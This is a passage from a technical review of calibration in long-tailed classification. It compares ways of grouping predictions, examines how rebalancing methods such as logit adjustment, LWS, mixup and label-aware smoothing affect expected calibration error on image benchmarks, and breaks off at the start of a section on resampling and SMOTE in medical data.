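The three-pattern classifier learned exact probabilities for a mix of 90% head and 10% tail images. On 1,000 images from a balanced mix, it labels the 795 images with pattern A or B "head" and the 205 with pattern C "tail". Its results look very different depending on whether "head" and "tail" refer to the label it predicted or to the true one:

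| Grouped by | Class | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Head | 795 | 91.3% | 62.3% | +29 |
| Predicted class | Tail | 205 | 81.6% | 97.6% | −16 |
| True class | Head | 500 | 94.1% | 99.0% | −5 |
| True class | Tail | 500 | 84.5% | 40.0% | +45 |

Both results come from the same mistakes. The classifier labels 300 tail images "head", with an average confidence of 86.5%. Grouping by predicted class counts these as errors among the head predictions, while grouping by true class counts them as errors on tail images. The classifier is overconfident by 19.8 points overall under either grouping.

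This error is arguably better described as a bias towards the head class than as overconfidence. For two-class problems, *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) distinguishes overconfidence, where probabilities lie too far from 50%, from a bias towards one class, where that class's probability is always too high. The classifier gives the head class 97.3%, 81.0% and 18.4% for the three patterns, but the correct values on the balanced mix are 80.0%, 32.2% and 2.4%. The classifier's probabilities are too high for all three patterns, so it is biased towards the head class. This makes its head predictions too confident and its tail predictions not confident enough.

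### A calibrated classifier can look overconfident

On the training mix, the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Average confidence and accuracy are both 93.7% for its head predictions and both 81.6% for its tail predictions. Grouping by true class still gives the same figures as on the balanced mix, including the 45-point gap on tail images, because changing the mix changes how many tail images there are but not how often each pattern appears among them. Overconfidence on images of a rare class is therefore not, by itself, evidence of miscalibration.

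Researchers who evaluate forecasts know this problem well, because judging forecasters only after extreme events rewards those who always predict them. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated outcomes that varied around a mean known to one forecaster. A second forecaster always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster had an average error of 0.64 and the second 2.51. But on the outcomes above 1.64, roughly the highest 5%, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the deliberately wrong forecasts looked better.

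*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example from a supermarket. Even if the sales forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the forecast for every item that sold nothing was too high, because no forecast can be below zero. Similarly, in a group that contains only tail images, any tail probability below 100% looks too low, even when the image leaves real doubt about its class.

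Tichy distinguishes a backward-looking question, "What was the forecast, given a certain outcome?", from a forward-looking one, "What will the outcome be, given a certain forecast?" Calibration concerns only the second. Trying to close the gap between confidence and accuracy among images of the same true class can make calibration worse. A classifier that labeled every image "tail" with 100% confidence would have no gap on tail images, but 90% of its predictions on the training mix would be wrong.

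### What users know

Someone who receives a prediction knows the predicted class and the confidence, but not the true class. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, consider a patient told that they have a disease with 60% probability. The patient wants to know what proportion of people given this diagnosis at 60% have the disease. Ordinary confidence calibration pools all diagnoses made at 60%, so opposite errors can cancel, as they did for sparrows and warblers. In one of their examples, the ECE is zero although half of the patients receive a diagnosis that is right 20% of the time and the other half receive one that is always right.

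They therefore propose top-label calibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class:

$$P(Y=k\mid \hat{Y}=k,\ \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } p.$$

The corresponding error, top-label ECE, is 40% in the patient example. For the three-pattern classifier on the balanced mix, it is 26.3%, compared with an ordinary ECE of 19.8%.

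Predicted classes can differ in calibration even without a long tail. Gupta and Ramdas tested a 50-layer network on the balanced CIFAR-10. Its predictions with confidence between 50% and 60% were about as accurate as they should be overall, but accuracy was around 20% for one predicted class and 90% for another. These two figures are uncertain because about 92% of the predictions had confidence above 90%, which left an average of roughly ten images per class in each lower bin. Across the four networks they tested, top-label ECE, which also splits predictions by predicted class, was often two to three times the ordinary ECE. Part of that increase may be noise, since the split leaves fewer predictions in each bin.

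Grouping by true class instead shows how many cases of a rare disease the classifier will miss, and how confidently, which matters to someone deciding whether to use it at all. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) argues that mistaking a tail class for a head class is generally riskier than the reverse. It defines the False Head Rate as the share of tail-class examples that a classifier assigns to a head class. In the three-pattern example, this rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%.

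These mistakes would also be hard to catch. If predictions with confidence below 80% went to a human expert, the expert would see none of the 300 images, because the classifier's lowest confidence is 81.0%. The same is true on the training mix, where its probabilities are exact. Recalibration can't solve this, because the images don't contain enough information to separate the classes. Users could lower the threshold for predicting the tail class or collect more informative images.

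### Evidence about the common classes

Most papers that find overconfidence on head classes don't compare confidence with accuracy for those classes. Zhong and colleagues rely on their plot of predicted probabilities from a network with rescaled class weights. Many head-class probabilities were close to 1, but the plot doesn't show accuracy. Zhong and colleagues also don't state whether the plot's classes are the true or the predicted ones.

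High confidence on head classes may be partly justified, because networks usually recognize them better. On ImageNet-LT, a network that Zhong and colleagues retrained in the same way was right on 61.8% of images whose true class was many-shot and 33.5% of those whose true class was few-shot. If its average confidence was less than 28 points lower on the few-shot images than on the many-shot ones, it was more overconfident on the few-shot images.

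Islam and colleagues support their claim with a plot of confidence against class frequency on CIFAR-100-LT. Like the plot by Zhong and colleagues, it can show that confidence is higher for common classes, but not that it's too high. Their correction provides some indirect evidence. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides every logit by the same number, which was 2.01 in their experiment at factor 100. They raised the divisor to 2.11 for the largest class and by less for smaller ones, and accuracy rose from 38.6% to 38.9%. We'd expect a small improvement from reducing the common classes' scores if the network was biased towards them, but a gain of 33 images in 10,000 is weak support.

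Chen and Su call overconfidence on head classes a natural result of testing on balanced data. Their main ECE results and reliability diagrams combine all classes, so these can't confirm the claim. It is still plausible if "head classes" means predictions of head classes, since the change in class mix alone makes those predictions overconfident in the three-pattern example.

### Evidence about the rare classes

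Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested networks trained on long-tailed versions of CIFAR, ImageNet and Places. They used balanced test sets and sorted the test examples by how rare their true class was in training. Accuracy fell and ECE rose steadily from the most common classes to the rarest. They explain that, for examples of rare classes, "the model overpredicts the probabilities of the typical class".

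This explanation describes a bias towards common classes, as in the three-pattern example. The researchers also fitted a correction that adds a score for each class to the logarithm of its probability. Rare classes needed larger positive scores, so their probabilities had generally been too low. Chen and Su could describe the same error as overconfidence on head classes. The two papers probably agree about what the networks do and differ only on which class to call overconfident when a network confidently labels a tail image "head".

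The same question applies to *Enhanced Long-Tailed Recognition with Contrastive CutMix Augmentation* (2024), which has separate reliability diagrams for the tail classes of CIFAR-100-LT. They show overconfidence with CutMix, a training method that pastes part of one image into another. If the images in those diagrams were chosen by true class, as they are for accuracy figures for few-shot classes, even a network whose probabilities are exact for the training class mix could look overconfident.

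### Rare and common birds

In their bird-sound study, Schwinger and colleagues group predictions in a third way, which is also used in class-wise ECE. They compare each species' predicted probabilities with how often it was present, whether or not the network would have predicted that species. In the three-pattern example, the head class gets an average probability of 76.3% and the tail class 23.7%, although each makes up 50% of the balanced mix. By this measure, the classifier is overconfident on the head class and underconfident on the tail class.

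Over all the test recordings, two of the four networks were slightly underconfident and two were overconfident:

| Network | Miscalibration score | Direction on rare species |
|---|---|---|
| Perch v2 | −0.9% | underconfident |
| ConvNeXt | −1.1% | underconfident |
| AudioProtoPNet | +4.4% | overconfident |
| BirdMAE | +7.0% | overconfident |

Schwinger and colleagues were surprised to find that less frequent species seemed better calibrated. For Perch v2 and ConvNeXt, a species' ECE rose roughly in line with the number of recordings containing it. For the other two networks, ECE varied widely among the less frequent species. A species that is almost never present can have a low ECE simply because nearly all its probabilities are close to zero.

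The researchers also directly compared the 19 most frequent species, which made up half of the data, with the rest. On the rarer species, AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were more overconfident at low probabilities and less underconfident at high ones. These networks therefore predicted rare birds too strongly, which is the opposite of a bias towards common classes.

Label shift could also produce this result, because Schwinger and colleagues defined rare species by the test recordings alone. A bird that is rare at a test site may have been common in the training data, which came from a public archive of recordings. Even a network whose probabilities were exactly right for the training data would then overestimate that bird's probability at the site. The study therefore doesn't show whether a shortage of training examples makes networks overconfident. The direction of the result also differs among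 the four networks on the same recordings, so neither the grouping of species nor the test mix can fully explain it.

### Differences that grouping can't explain

An input can be atypical even if its class is common. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in the network's last layer, and called an input atypical if it had low density under every Gaussian. Among predictions with similar confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and so more overconfident. Atypical inputs also had a higher ECE in networks trained on balanced data.

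Grouping by outcome can't cause this effect, because calculating how atypical an image is doesn't require its label. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proved a version of it for logistic regression on Gaussian data with two equally common classes. If the true relationship is weak enough and the training set is large but comparable in size to the number of features, overconfidence increases with distance from the centre of the data, and more steeply with fewer training examples per feature. Rare classes may therefore be harder to calibrate, since five training images leave out much of a class's natural variety. But the theorem doesn't prove this, because it has no rare class.

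A related pattern appears in language models that recommend products. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models for ten recommendations per user and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as a hit if the title was in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% across three catalogues, while the hit rate ranged from 39% to 99%. All four models were underconfident on films and overconfident on Amazon toys.

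Ravikumar also divided users by the popularity of an item they had chosen but that the models hadn't seen. On the toys, users with less popular items received fewer hits. The rate fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for Mistral Large and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while confidence hardly changed:

| Model | ECE on toys, popular items | ECE on toys, unpopular items |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.2% | 58.8% |
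| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.1% | 49.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.8% | 34.9% |

On Yelp businesses the differences were much smaller, and for Llama the ECE was slightly lower on unpopular items.

Grouping users by their hidden item is not the forward-looking test that Tichy recommends, because that item isn't available when a model makes its recommendations. It also differs from grouping by true class, because a recommendation can be a hit without matching the hidden item, so users with unpopular items didn't have to have fewer hits. The difference between catalogues is stronger evidence, because a shop knows which catalogue it is using. Even so, Ravikumar suspects that the models' confidence reflected how good their recommendations were, not the chance that the titles existed. The audit shows that confidence did not follow accuracy for less familiar products, but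 it provides little evidence about how image classifiers treat rare classes.

### When tail predictions are overconfident too

A classifier that outputs exact training probabilities is underconfident in its tail predictions on a balanced mix. Overfitting pushes those predictions toward overconfidence. Suppose training doubles the logits of the three-pattern classifier without changing the classes it predicts. The confidence of its tail predictions rises from 81.6% to 95.2%. They are still slightly underconfident on the balanced mix, where 97.6% of them are right, but overconfident by more than 13 points on the training mix, where 81.6% are right. The logits would have to grow to about 2.5 times their original size before tail predictions became overconfident on the balanced mix too.

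Overfitting can also lower accuracy, as in the simulation by Lyu and colleagues with a 15% minority. As confidence approaches 100% there, overconfidence by true class approaches the test error rates, but grouping by predicted class gives different figures:

| Grouping and test mix | Overconfidence, minority | Overconfidence, majority |
|---|---|---|
| True class, either mix | 25.1 points | 3.1 points |
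| Predicted class, 85:15 mix | 19.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Predicted class, balanced mix | 4.0 points | 20.6 points |

On the original mix, both groupings show more overconfidence for the minority. On a balanced mix, majority predictions become more overconfident than minority predictions, because a larger share of them are really minority examples. But minority predictions are still overconfident, unlike those of the three-pattern classifier with exact probabilities.

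The most informative test for overfitting would therefore be to measure the calibration of tail predictions on new data with the same class mix as the training set. A network that had learned exact probabilities would be calibrated on such data, so clear overconfidence would point to errors in learning. The balanced benchmarks are less suitable because the change in class mix can hide this overconfidence.

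## What do rebalancing methods do to calibration on image benchmarks?

Researchers designed most rebalancing methods to recognize rare classes more often, not to improve calibration. Most of them still lower ECE on balanced test sets, but by very different amounts. Correcting only for the class mix can leave a network badly overconfident. The largest reductions come from also training on softer labels, for which the loss is lowest at a confidence below 100%. On iNaturalist, some of these combinations make the network underconfident.

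### Weighted losses

A class-weighted loss counts each image from a rare class more heavily. If the weights are inversely proportional to class size, every class has the same total influence on training. In the three-pattern example, each tail image would count nine times as much as a head image, and the loss would be lowest when the network predicted the probabilities for a balanced mix of classes. For pattern B, the probability of the head class would be 32.2% instead of 81.0%. With unlimited data, a network that reached this minimum would be calibrated on a balanced test set.

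With limited data, a network may fit every training image, and then class weights in the loss make little difference. Zhong and colleagues tested the class-balanced loss of Cui and colleagues, whose weights are milder than inverse class size because each extra image of a common class adds less information. On CIFAR-100-LT, networks trained with this loss had an ECE of 20.2% at an imbalance factor of 100, 19.1% at 50 and 13.9% at 10. Zhong and colleagues explain that the weights change how much an image counts but not its label, so the target probability for the true class is still 100%.

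The plain network had an ECE of 38.1% at an imbalance factor of 100, but weighting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the weighted loss apparently replaced only one component of a larger method that also included mixup.

### Retraining the final layer

Kang and colleagues introduced two other methods in 2020, both of which train a network in two stages. The first stage trains the whole network on the original, imbalanced data. The second trains only the final layer, using balanced samples in which every class is equally likely to appear. The idea is that a network can still learn useful features from imbalanced data, so only the final layer needs rebalancing.

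Classifier retraining (cRT) learns new weights for the final layer. Learnable weight scaling (LWS) keeps the old weight vectors and learns one number per class to scale its vector. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet-LT, cRT learns about two million weights and LWS learns 1,000 numbers.

On ImageNet-LT, Zhong and colleagues found that cRT raised accuracy from 45.7% to 50.3% and lowered ECE from 13.7% to 8.97%. LWS did better on both, with 51.2% accuracy and 4.89% ECE. Memorization may explain the difference. With class-balanced sampling, an image from a class of 5 images appears 256 times as often as one from a class of 1,280, and cRT can memorize the repeated images more easily because it has far more free weights than LWS.

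LWS hardly helped on CIFAR-100-LT at imbalance factor 100, where ECE was still 36.3%. According to *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2024), even naive models can perfectly overfit this training set. If the network already classifies every training image correctly and confidently, rescaling the classes can correct almost nothing.

### Logit-adjusted losses

The logit-adjusted loss of Menon and colleagues adds the logarithm of each class's training share to its logit during training. Balanced Softmax is the same loss. In *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021) proposed a version that also adds the logarithm of the number of classes to every logit. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so this version is also equivalent when the test set is balanced.

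With this loss, ECE on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 fell from 38.2% to 24.3%, and accuracy rose from 38.3% to 43.5%. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues saw a similar drop in ECE with Balanced Softmax, from 31.5% to 23.1% in the runs they plotted. Most of the calibration error remained in both cases.

Sanchez Aimar and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that logit adjustment needs probabilities that are calibrated on the training mix. Suppose the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The adjustment then shifts the difference between their logits by log 100, or 4.6. Consider a test image from the smallest class, and ignore all other classes:

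| Lead of the largest class before adjustment | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | largest class, 88% | smallest class, 93% |
| 10 | largest class, nearly 100% | largest class, 99.5% |

If overfitting has made the logits too large, a fixed adjustment to them is too small to matter. Building the adjustment into the loss doesn't avoid the problem, because training can make the logits large enough to outweigh it.

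Sanchez Aimar and colleagues also extended logit adjustment to an ensemble of three classifiers that share most of their layers. They trained one for the original class mix, one for a balanced mix and one for a reversed mix, where the rare classes become the common ones. Averaging the three sets of logits cancels the opposite biases, provided the underlying probabilities are calibrated on the training mix. With ordinary labels, this ensemble still had an ECE of 17.6%, so they added mixup.

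### Mixup

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and gives each blend a matching blend of their labels:

$$\tilde{x}=\xi x_i+(1-\xi)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\xi y_i+(1-\xi)y_j.$$

An image blended from 70% sparrow and 30% warbler has a target of 70% sparrow and 30% warbler. Predicting 99% sparrow would give a higher loss than predicting 70%, so training no longer always pushes confidence towards 100%.

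The share $\xi$ is drawn at random from a beta distribution with a parameter $\alpha$. Zhong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 on ImageNet-LT, so about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one image. Larger values of $\alpha$ produce more even blends.

Unlike resampling, mixup leaves the long-tailed class distribution unchanged. Xu and colleagues proved this for mixup that blends randomly chosen pairs of examples. They saw it as a weakness, but Sanchez Aimar and colleagues point out that it makes mixup suitable for logit adjustment, because the class shares in the formula remain correct.

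Zhong and colleagues tried mixup in each stage of cRT and LWS. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet-LT, the ECEs were:

| Method | No mixup | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy (one stage) | 13.7% | 7.98% | – | – |
| cRT | 8.97% | 5.62% | 3.32% | 3.13% |
| LWS | 4.89% | 2.23% | 5.01% | 8.04% |

Mixup in the first stage helped every method. In the second stage it helped cRT but not LWS, and using it in both stages raised the ECE of LWS to 8.04%. Networks with 101 and 152 layers showed the same pattern, so it isn't due to a single run. LWS with mixup in the first stage was already close to calibrated, and softening its predictions further may have made it underconfident, but ECE alone doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

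Sanchez Aimar and colleagues compared methods on the CIFAR datasets at factor 100, taking some of the figures from earlier papers:

| Method | CIFAR-100-LT accuracy | CIFAR-100-LT ECE | CIFAR-10-LT accuracy | CIFAR-10-LT ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.8% | 32.0% | 71.3% | 19.1% |
| Logit-adjusted loss of Xu and colleagues | 43.5% | 24.3% | 78.7% | 11.0% |
| Ensemble without mixup | 49.2% | 17.6% | 80.5% | 11.0% |
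| Mixup alone | 40.8% | 9.6% | 72.9% | 3.7% |
| Ensemble with mixup | 52.0% | 4.9% | 84.2% | 6.3% |

Mixup alone removed more than two thirds of the ECE on both datasets while adding only about two points of accuracy.

### Conflicting results for mixup

Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit from mixup. On CIFAR-100-LT at imbalance factor 100, their network with mixup had an ECE of 32.7%, compared with the 9.6% that Sanchez Aimar and colleagues measured. The likely cause is that Xu and colleagues, according to their appendix, "fine-tuned" all mixup models after the 120th of 200 passes through the data. This apparently means that the last 80 passes used ordinary images and labels, which would give the network plenty of time to become overconfident again.

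Another number in their paper supports this explanation. They compare their method with that of Zhong and colleagues, and list an ECE of 10.8% for the latter after its first stage, which trains with mixup throughout. This is close to the result of Sanchez Aimar and colleagues.

The difference in training also casts doubt on the claim by Sanchez Aimar and colleagues that two variants of mixup, Remix and UniMix, tend to sacrifice calibration. Remix changes the blended labels in favour of rare classes, and UniMix, proposed by Xu and colleagues, changes both the blends and the choice of pairs. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues compare their own 9.6% for ordinary mixup with two results from Xu and colleagues, 33.6% for Remix and 23.0% for UniMix combined with a logit-adjusted loss. But under the training schedule of Xu and colleagues, ordinary mixup scored 32.7%, about the same as Remix, and UniMix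 without the adjusted loss scored 27.1%, so the variants may be no worse than ordinary mixup.

### Label-aware smoothing

Label smoothing also replaces the target of 100% with a lower one, but without blending images. Zhong and colleagues made the amount of smoothing depend on class size. For an image of class *y*, with *K* classes in total, the target probability of class *i* is

$$q_i=\begin{cases}1-\epsilon_y & \text{if } i=y,\\[2pt] \dfrac{\epsilon_y}{K-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

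and the loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$. The smoothing factor rises with the number of training images $N_y$:

$$\epsilon_y=\epsilon_{\min}+(\epsilon_{\max}-\epsilon_{\min})\,\sin\!\left[\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{N_y-N_{\min}}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}\right].$$

On CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100, $\epsilon$ is 0.4 for the largest class and 0.1 for the smallest. The true class's target probability is therefore 60% for the largest class, about 81% for a class with 100 images and 90% for the smallest. The logits that minimize the loss are now finite, with the true class leading every other class by 5.0 if it is the largest and by 6.8 if it is the smallest.

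Label-aware smoothing applies more smoothing to head classes because Zhong and colleagues believe cross-entropy makes networks most overconfident on them. With this method, the probabilities in their plots are much lower for head and medium classes and slightly higher for tail classes.

Unequal smoothing also favours rare classes. Suppose an image is equally likely to come from the largest or the smallest class. Averaging the two targets gives the largest class about 30% and the smallest 45%, so the network should predict the smallest. This could explain some of the accuracy gain, even if head classes weren't the most overconfident. Zhong and colleagues chose the smoothing factors by comparing accuracies, not ECEs.

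Their full method, MiSLAS, uses mixup in the first stage and label-aware smoothing in the second. The second stage rescales the classes as in LWS and also allows small changes to the weights. It updates the averages that the network's normalization layers use, too, because balanced sampling changes them. Adding components to LWS on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 gave:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
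| LWS | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| LWS with mixup in the first stage | 44.2% | 22.5% |
| Full method | 47.0% | 4.83% |

At imbalance factors of 50 and 10, the full method had an ECE of 2.25% and 1.73%, respectively. A plain network trained on all of CIFAR-100, which is balanced, had an ECE of 12.2%. A method with a low ECE on a long-tailed benchmark may therefore be correcting overconfidence that also occurs with balanced data, in addition to the damage from imbalance.

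### Underconfidence on iNaturalist

The same recipe doesn't work equally well everywhere. With mixup in the first stage, Zhong and colleagues measured these ECEs:

| Benchmark | cRT | LWS | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT (factor 100) | 10.6% | 15.6% | 3.70% |
| CIFAR-100-LT (factor 100) | 13.8% | 22.5% | 4.83% |
| ImageNet-LT | 5.62% | 2.23% | 1.83% |
| Places-LT | 12.4% | 11.7% | 3.59% |
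| iNaturalist 2018 | 1.79% | 9.41% (underconfident) | 7.67% (underconfident) |

The full method was the most accurate of the three on all five benchmarks and the best calibrated on four. On iNaturalist, cRT had by far the lowest ECE but was slightly less accurate (70.2%) than LWS (70.9%) and the full method (71.6%). The iNaturalist test set has over 24,000 images, so these differences in ECE are too large to be due to chance.

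The underconfidence most likely comes from LWS itself, whose rescaling the full method also uses. Mixup isn't the whole cause, because Zhong and colleagues also label LWS without mixup as underconfident in their reliability diagrams. Label-aware smoothing is an unlikely cause, because LWS with mixup doesn't use it and is even more underconfident. The smoothing is also mild, with a target of about 97% for an average iNaturalist species, which has 54 training images. It remains unclear why rescaling lowers confidence too far on iNaturalist but not on Places-LT.

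### Class mix or softer labels?

The results make it possible to compare a correction for the class mix with softer labels:

| Training | ImageNet-LT ECE | CIFAR-100-LT ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 13.7% | 31.5% |
| Corrected for class mix | 4.89% (LWS) | 23.1% (Balanced Softmax) |
| Softer labels | 7.98% (mixup) | 9.6% (mixup) |
| Both | 2.23% (LWS and mixup) | 4.1% (ensemble with mixup) |

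The ImageNet-LT figures come from Zhong and colleagues, and the CIFAR-100-LT figures come from Sanchez Aimar and colleagues. The 9.6% on CIFAR-100-LT is an average over five runs, while the other figures for that benchmark come from the runs they plotted. Correcting for the class mix reduced expected calibration error by between 8 and 9 points on both benchmarks. Mixup reduced it by about 6 points on ImageNet-LT and 22 on CIFAR-100-LT, so softer labels helped more where the original overconfidence was greater.

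This division is only rough, because the ensemble combines three classifiers, which lowers ECE by itself. Without mixup, its ECE was 16.9% in the plotted run, about 6 points less than that of a single classifier with Balanced Softmax. The correction also depends on the method, since LWS removed less than 2 points on CIFAR-100-LT.

Softer labels can also hide an uncorrected class mix. The three-pattern classifier has an ECE of 19.8% on the balanced mix, entirely because the mix has changed. Suppose softer training simply halved its logits:

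| Pattern | Prediction | Original confidence | Confidence with halved logits | Accuracy on the balanced mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | head | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.0% |
| B | head | 81.0% | 67.4% | 32.2% |
| C | tail | 81.6% | 67.8% | 97.6% |

The ECE falls to 7.1%, but the classifier still labels 300 of 500 tail images "head". It is overconfident by 35 points on pattern B and underconfident by 30 on pattern C, and these errors partly cancel in the ECE because both patterns fall into the same bin. On the training mix, it was perfectly calibrated before and is now underconfident by 12 points.

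Mixup does more than halve logits, but its low ECE on a balanced test set could arise in the same way. That low ECE therefore doesn't prove that the network is calibrated on the training mix, as logit adjustment requires. Sanchez Aimar and colleagues used a different check, averaging each classifier's probabilities over the balanced test set and comparing the averages with the class mix that classifier was meant for. The ensemble's averages matched most closely at $\alpha=0.4$, the value they used.

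The check suits the ensemble, which should give every class the same average probability on a balanced test set, but it is less suitable for the classifiers meant for other mixes. The three-pattern classifier's probabilities are exact for a mix with 90% head images, but on balanced data its average probability for the head class is only 76.3%. Testing on new images with the training mix would be more direct.

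The ensemble had its lowest error close to the theoretically recommended amount of adjustment when trained with mixup, but at a somewhat stronger adjustment when trained without it. This is some indirect evidence that its probabilities were further from correct without mixup.

### When accuracy and ECE move apart

A rebalancing method can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. LDAM requires the true class's score to exceed the others by a margin, which is larger for rare classes. Xu and colleagues combined it with DRW, which gives rare classes more weight late in training. On CIFAR-100-LT at imbalance factor 100, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 42.0%, but ECE rose from 38.2% to 42.2%. At factor 10, accuracy rose by 3 points and ECE by nearly 8.

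The margin helps explain this. During training, LDAM subtracts the margin from the true class's score, so the network learns a higher score to compensate. At test time nothing is subtracted, so the higher score produces higher confidence.

Retraining the final layer with ordinary labels can also undo some of mixup's calibration benefit. On CIFAR-100-LT, Xu and colleagues report 40.3% accuracy and an ECE of 10.8% for the first stage of Zhong and colleagues' method. After a second stage with ordinary labels, Zhong and colleagues measured 44.2% accuracy and an ECE of 22.5% with LWS, and 45.1% and 13.8% with cRT. But on ImageNet-LT, both methods improved both accuracy and ECE.

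In a milder case, from the comparison by Sanchez Aimar and colleagues on CIFAR-10-LT, mixup alone had a lower ECE than the ensemble with mixup (3.7% versus 6.3%) but was 11 points less accurate. The better choice depends on the use, but most people who need to recognize the rare classes would choose the ensemble.

In an extreme case, ECE is low because the classifier has learned very little. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) trained classifiers on an artificial ten-class dataset with an imbalance of 30 to 1. On a balanced test set, those trained with cross-entropy or one of three newly proposed losses were only about 16% accurate, where guessing would give 10%. Their ECE was small because they gave every class a probability close to 10%. Balanced Softmax and logit adjustment gave higher accuracy.

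### Newer results

Later work supports the use of softer targets. In 2023, Xu and colleagues trained three networks together with a logit-adjusted loss. Each network also learned from the others' features and probabilities, which are softer than a label that gives one class 100%. The ensemble reached an accuracy of 56.3% and an ECE of 1.82% on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100, and 60.6% and 1.33% on ImageNet-LT. A single network from the group was almost as well calibrated, with ECEs of 2.33% on CIFAR-100-LT and 1.96% on ImageNet-LT.

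The ensemble has lower ECEs than Zhong and colleagues' full method on both benchmarks, but its networks were also trained with stronger image alterations and, on CIFAR-100-LT, 25 times as much weight decay. Xu and colleagues measured how each component affected accuracy but not ECE, so the softer targets may explain only part of the improvement.

The effect of combining label-aware smoothing with other methods is also hard to judge. Xu and colleagues (2021) added it to UniMix and their logit-adjusted loss, and reported an ECE of 1.44% on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100. They give the ECE before smoothing as 3.24%, but their main results list 23.0% for what appears to be the same method. They don't explain this difference, which is much larger than the improvement from smoothing.

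Recent studies of retraining have concentrated on accuracy. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* found that accuracy kept rising with stronger label smoothing in the second stage. But the best strength for accuracy needn't be the best for calibration. A smoothing factor of 0.9, for instance, would set a target of only 10% for the true class. With 100 classes, that would still be by far the largest target, so the network could be accurate but extremely underconfident.

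In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained networks with Balanced Softmax and then retrained the final layer on balanced samples. Accuracy on few-shot classes rose in all eight combinations of dataset and imbalance factor, including by 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-LT at factor 100 and by 6.9 points on ImageNet-LT. They didn't measure calibration, but they recommend studying it separately for common and rare classes.

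There is reason to expect poor calibration from their method, because its second stage corrects for the class mix twice. It trains on balanced samples but keeps the adjustment for the long-tailed mix in the loss. If training reached the minimum of this loss, the probabilities would suit a reversed mix, in which the rare classes are common, as they would after adjusting the logits a second time.

The results of Terven and colleagues are consistent with such an overcorrection. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 54.5% on many-shot classes and from 51.0% to 49.4% overall. On Places-LT, the network ended up less accurate on many-shot classes (26.2%) than on few-shot ones (28.4%). Overall accuracy still rose slightly on that dataset, so the second correction may have offset a remaining bias towards common classes there.

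### Test sets with a natural class mix

All the ECEs for rebalanced networks come from balanced test sets, and the ranking could change on other mixes. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy on several versions of the CIFAR-100 test set after training at factor 100:

| Test set | Cross-entropy | Logit-adjusted loss of Menon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same long tail as in training | 63.5% | 59.1% |
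| Balanced | 38.3% | 43.9% |
| Reversed long tail | 14.0% | 26.4% |

The adjusted network was more accurate on the balanced and reversed test sets but less accurate on the one that resembled the training data. Xu and colleagues report only accuracy for these test sets. In the three-pattern example, where the original probabilities are exact, the same adjustment raises the ECE on the training mix from zero to 23.9%. A rebalanced network that is well calibrated on a benchmark may therefore need its probabilities corrected again for data with a natural class mix.

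## Why does resampling distort predicted risks in medical and tabular data?

Resampling a training set until its classes are equal in size makes a rare outcome look much more common than it is. A model trained on such data overestimates the risk for real patients. Most medical test sets keep the natural class mix, so rebalancing usually harms calibration on them.

### Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE

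Suppose 100 patients in a training set of 2,000 had the outcome, often called the event, and 1,900 did not. Three methods are common for making the groups equal:

- Random undersampling keeps the 100 events and a random 100 of the non-events, and throws away the other 1,800 patients.
- Random oversampling redraws events with replacement until there are 1,900, so each appears 19 times on average.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) adds 1,800 artificial events, each placed between two real ones.

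To make an artificial event, SMOTE takes a real one, $x$, and picks another, $x'$, from its nearest neighbours among the events, usually the nearest five. It then draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+u\,(x'-x).$$

If one patient is 40 years old with a 60 mm tumour, the other is 50 with an 80 mm tumour, and $u$ is 0.3, the artificial patient is 43 with a 66 mm tumour. The varied examples are meant to cause less overfitting than exact copies. But interpolation can produce impossible patients, such as one with 1.3 previous pregnancies.

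### How balancing inflates the odds

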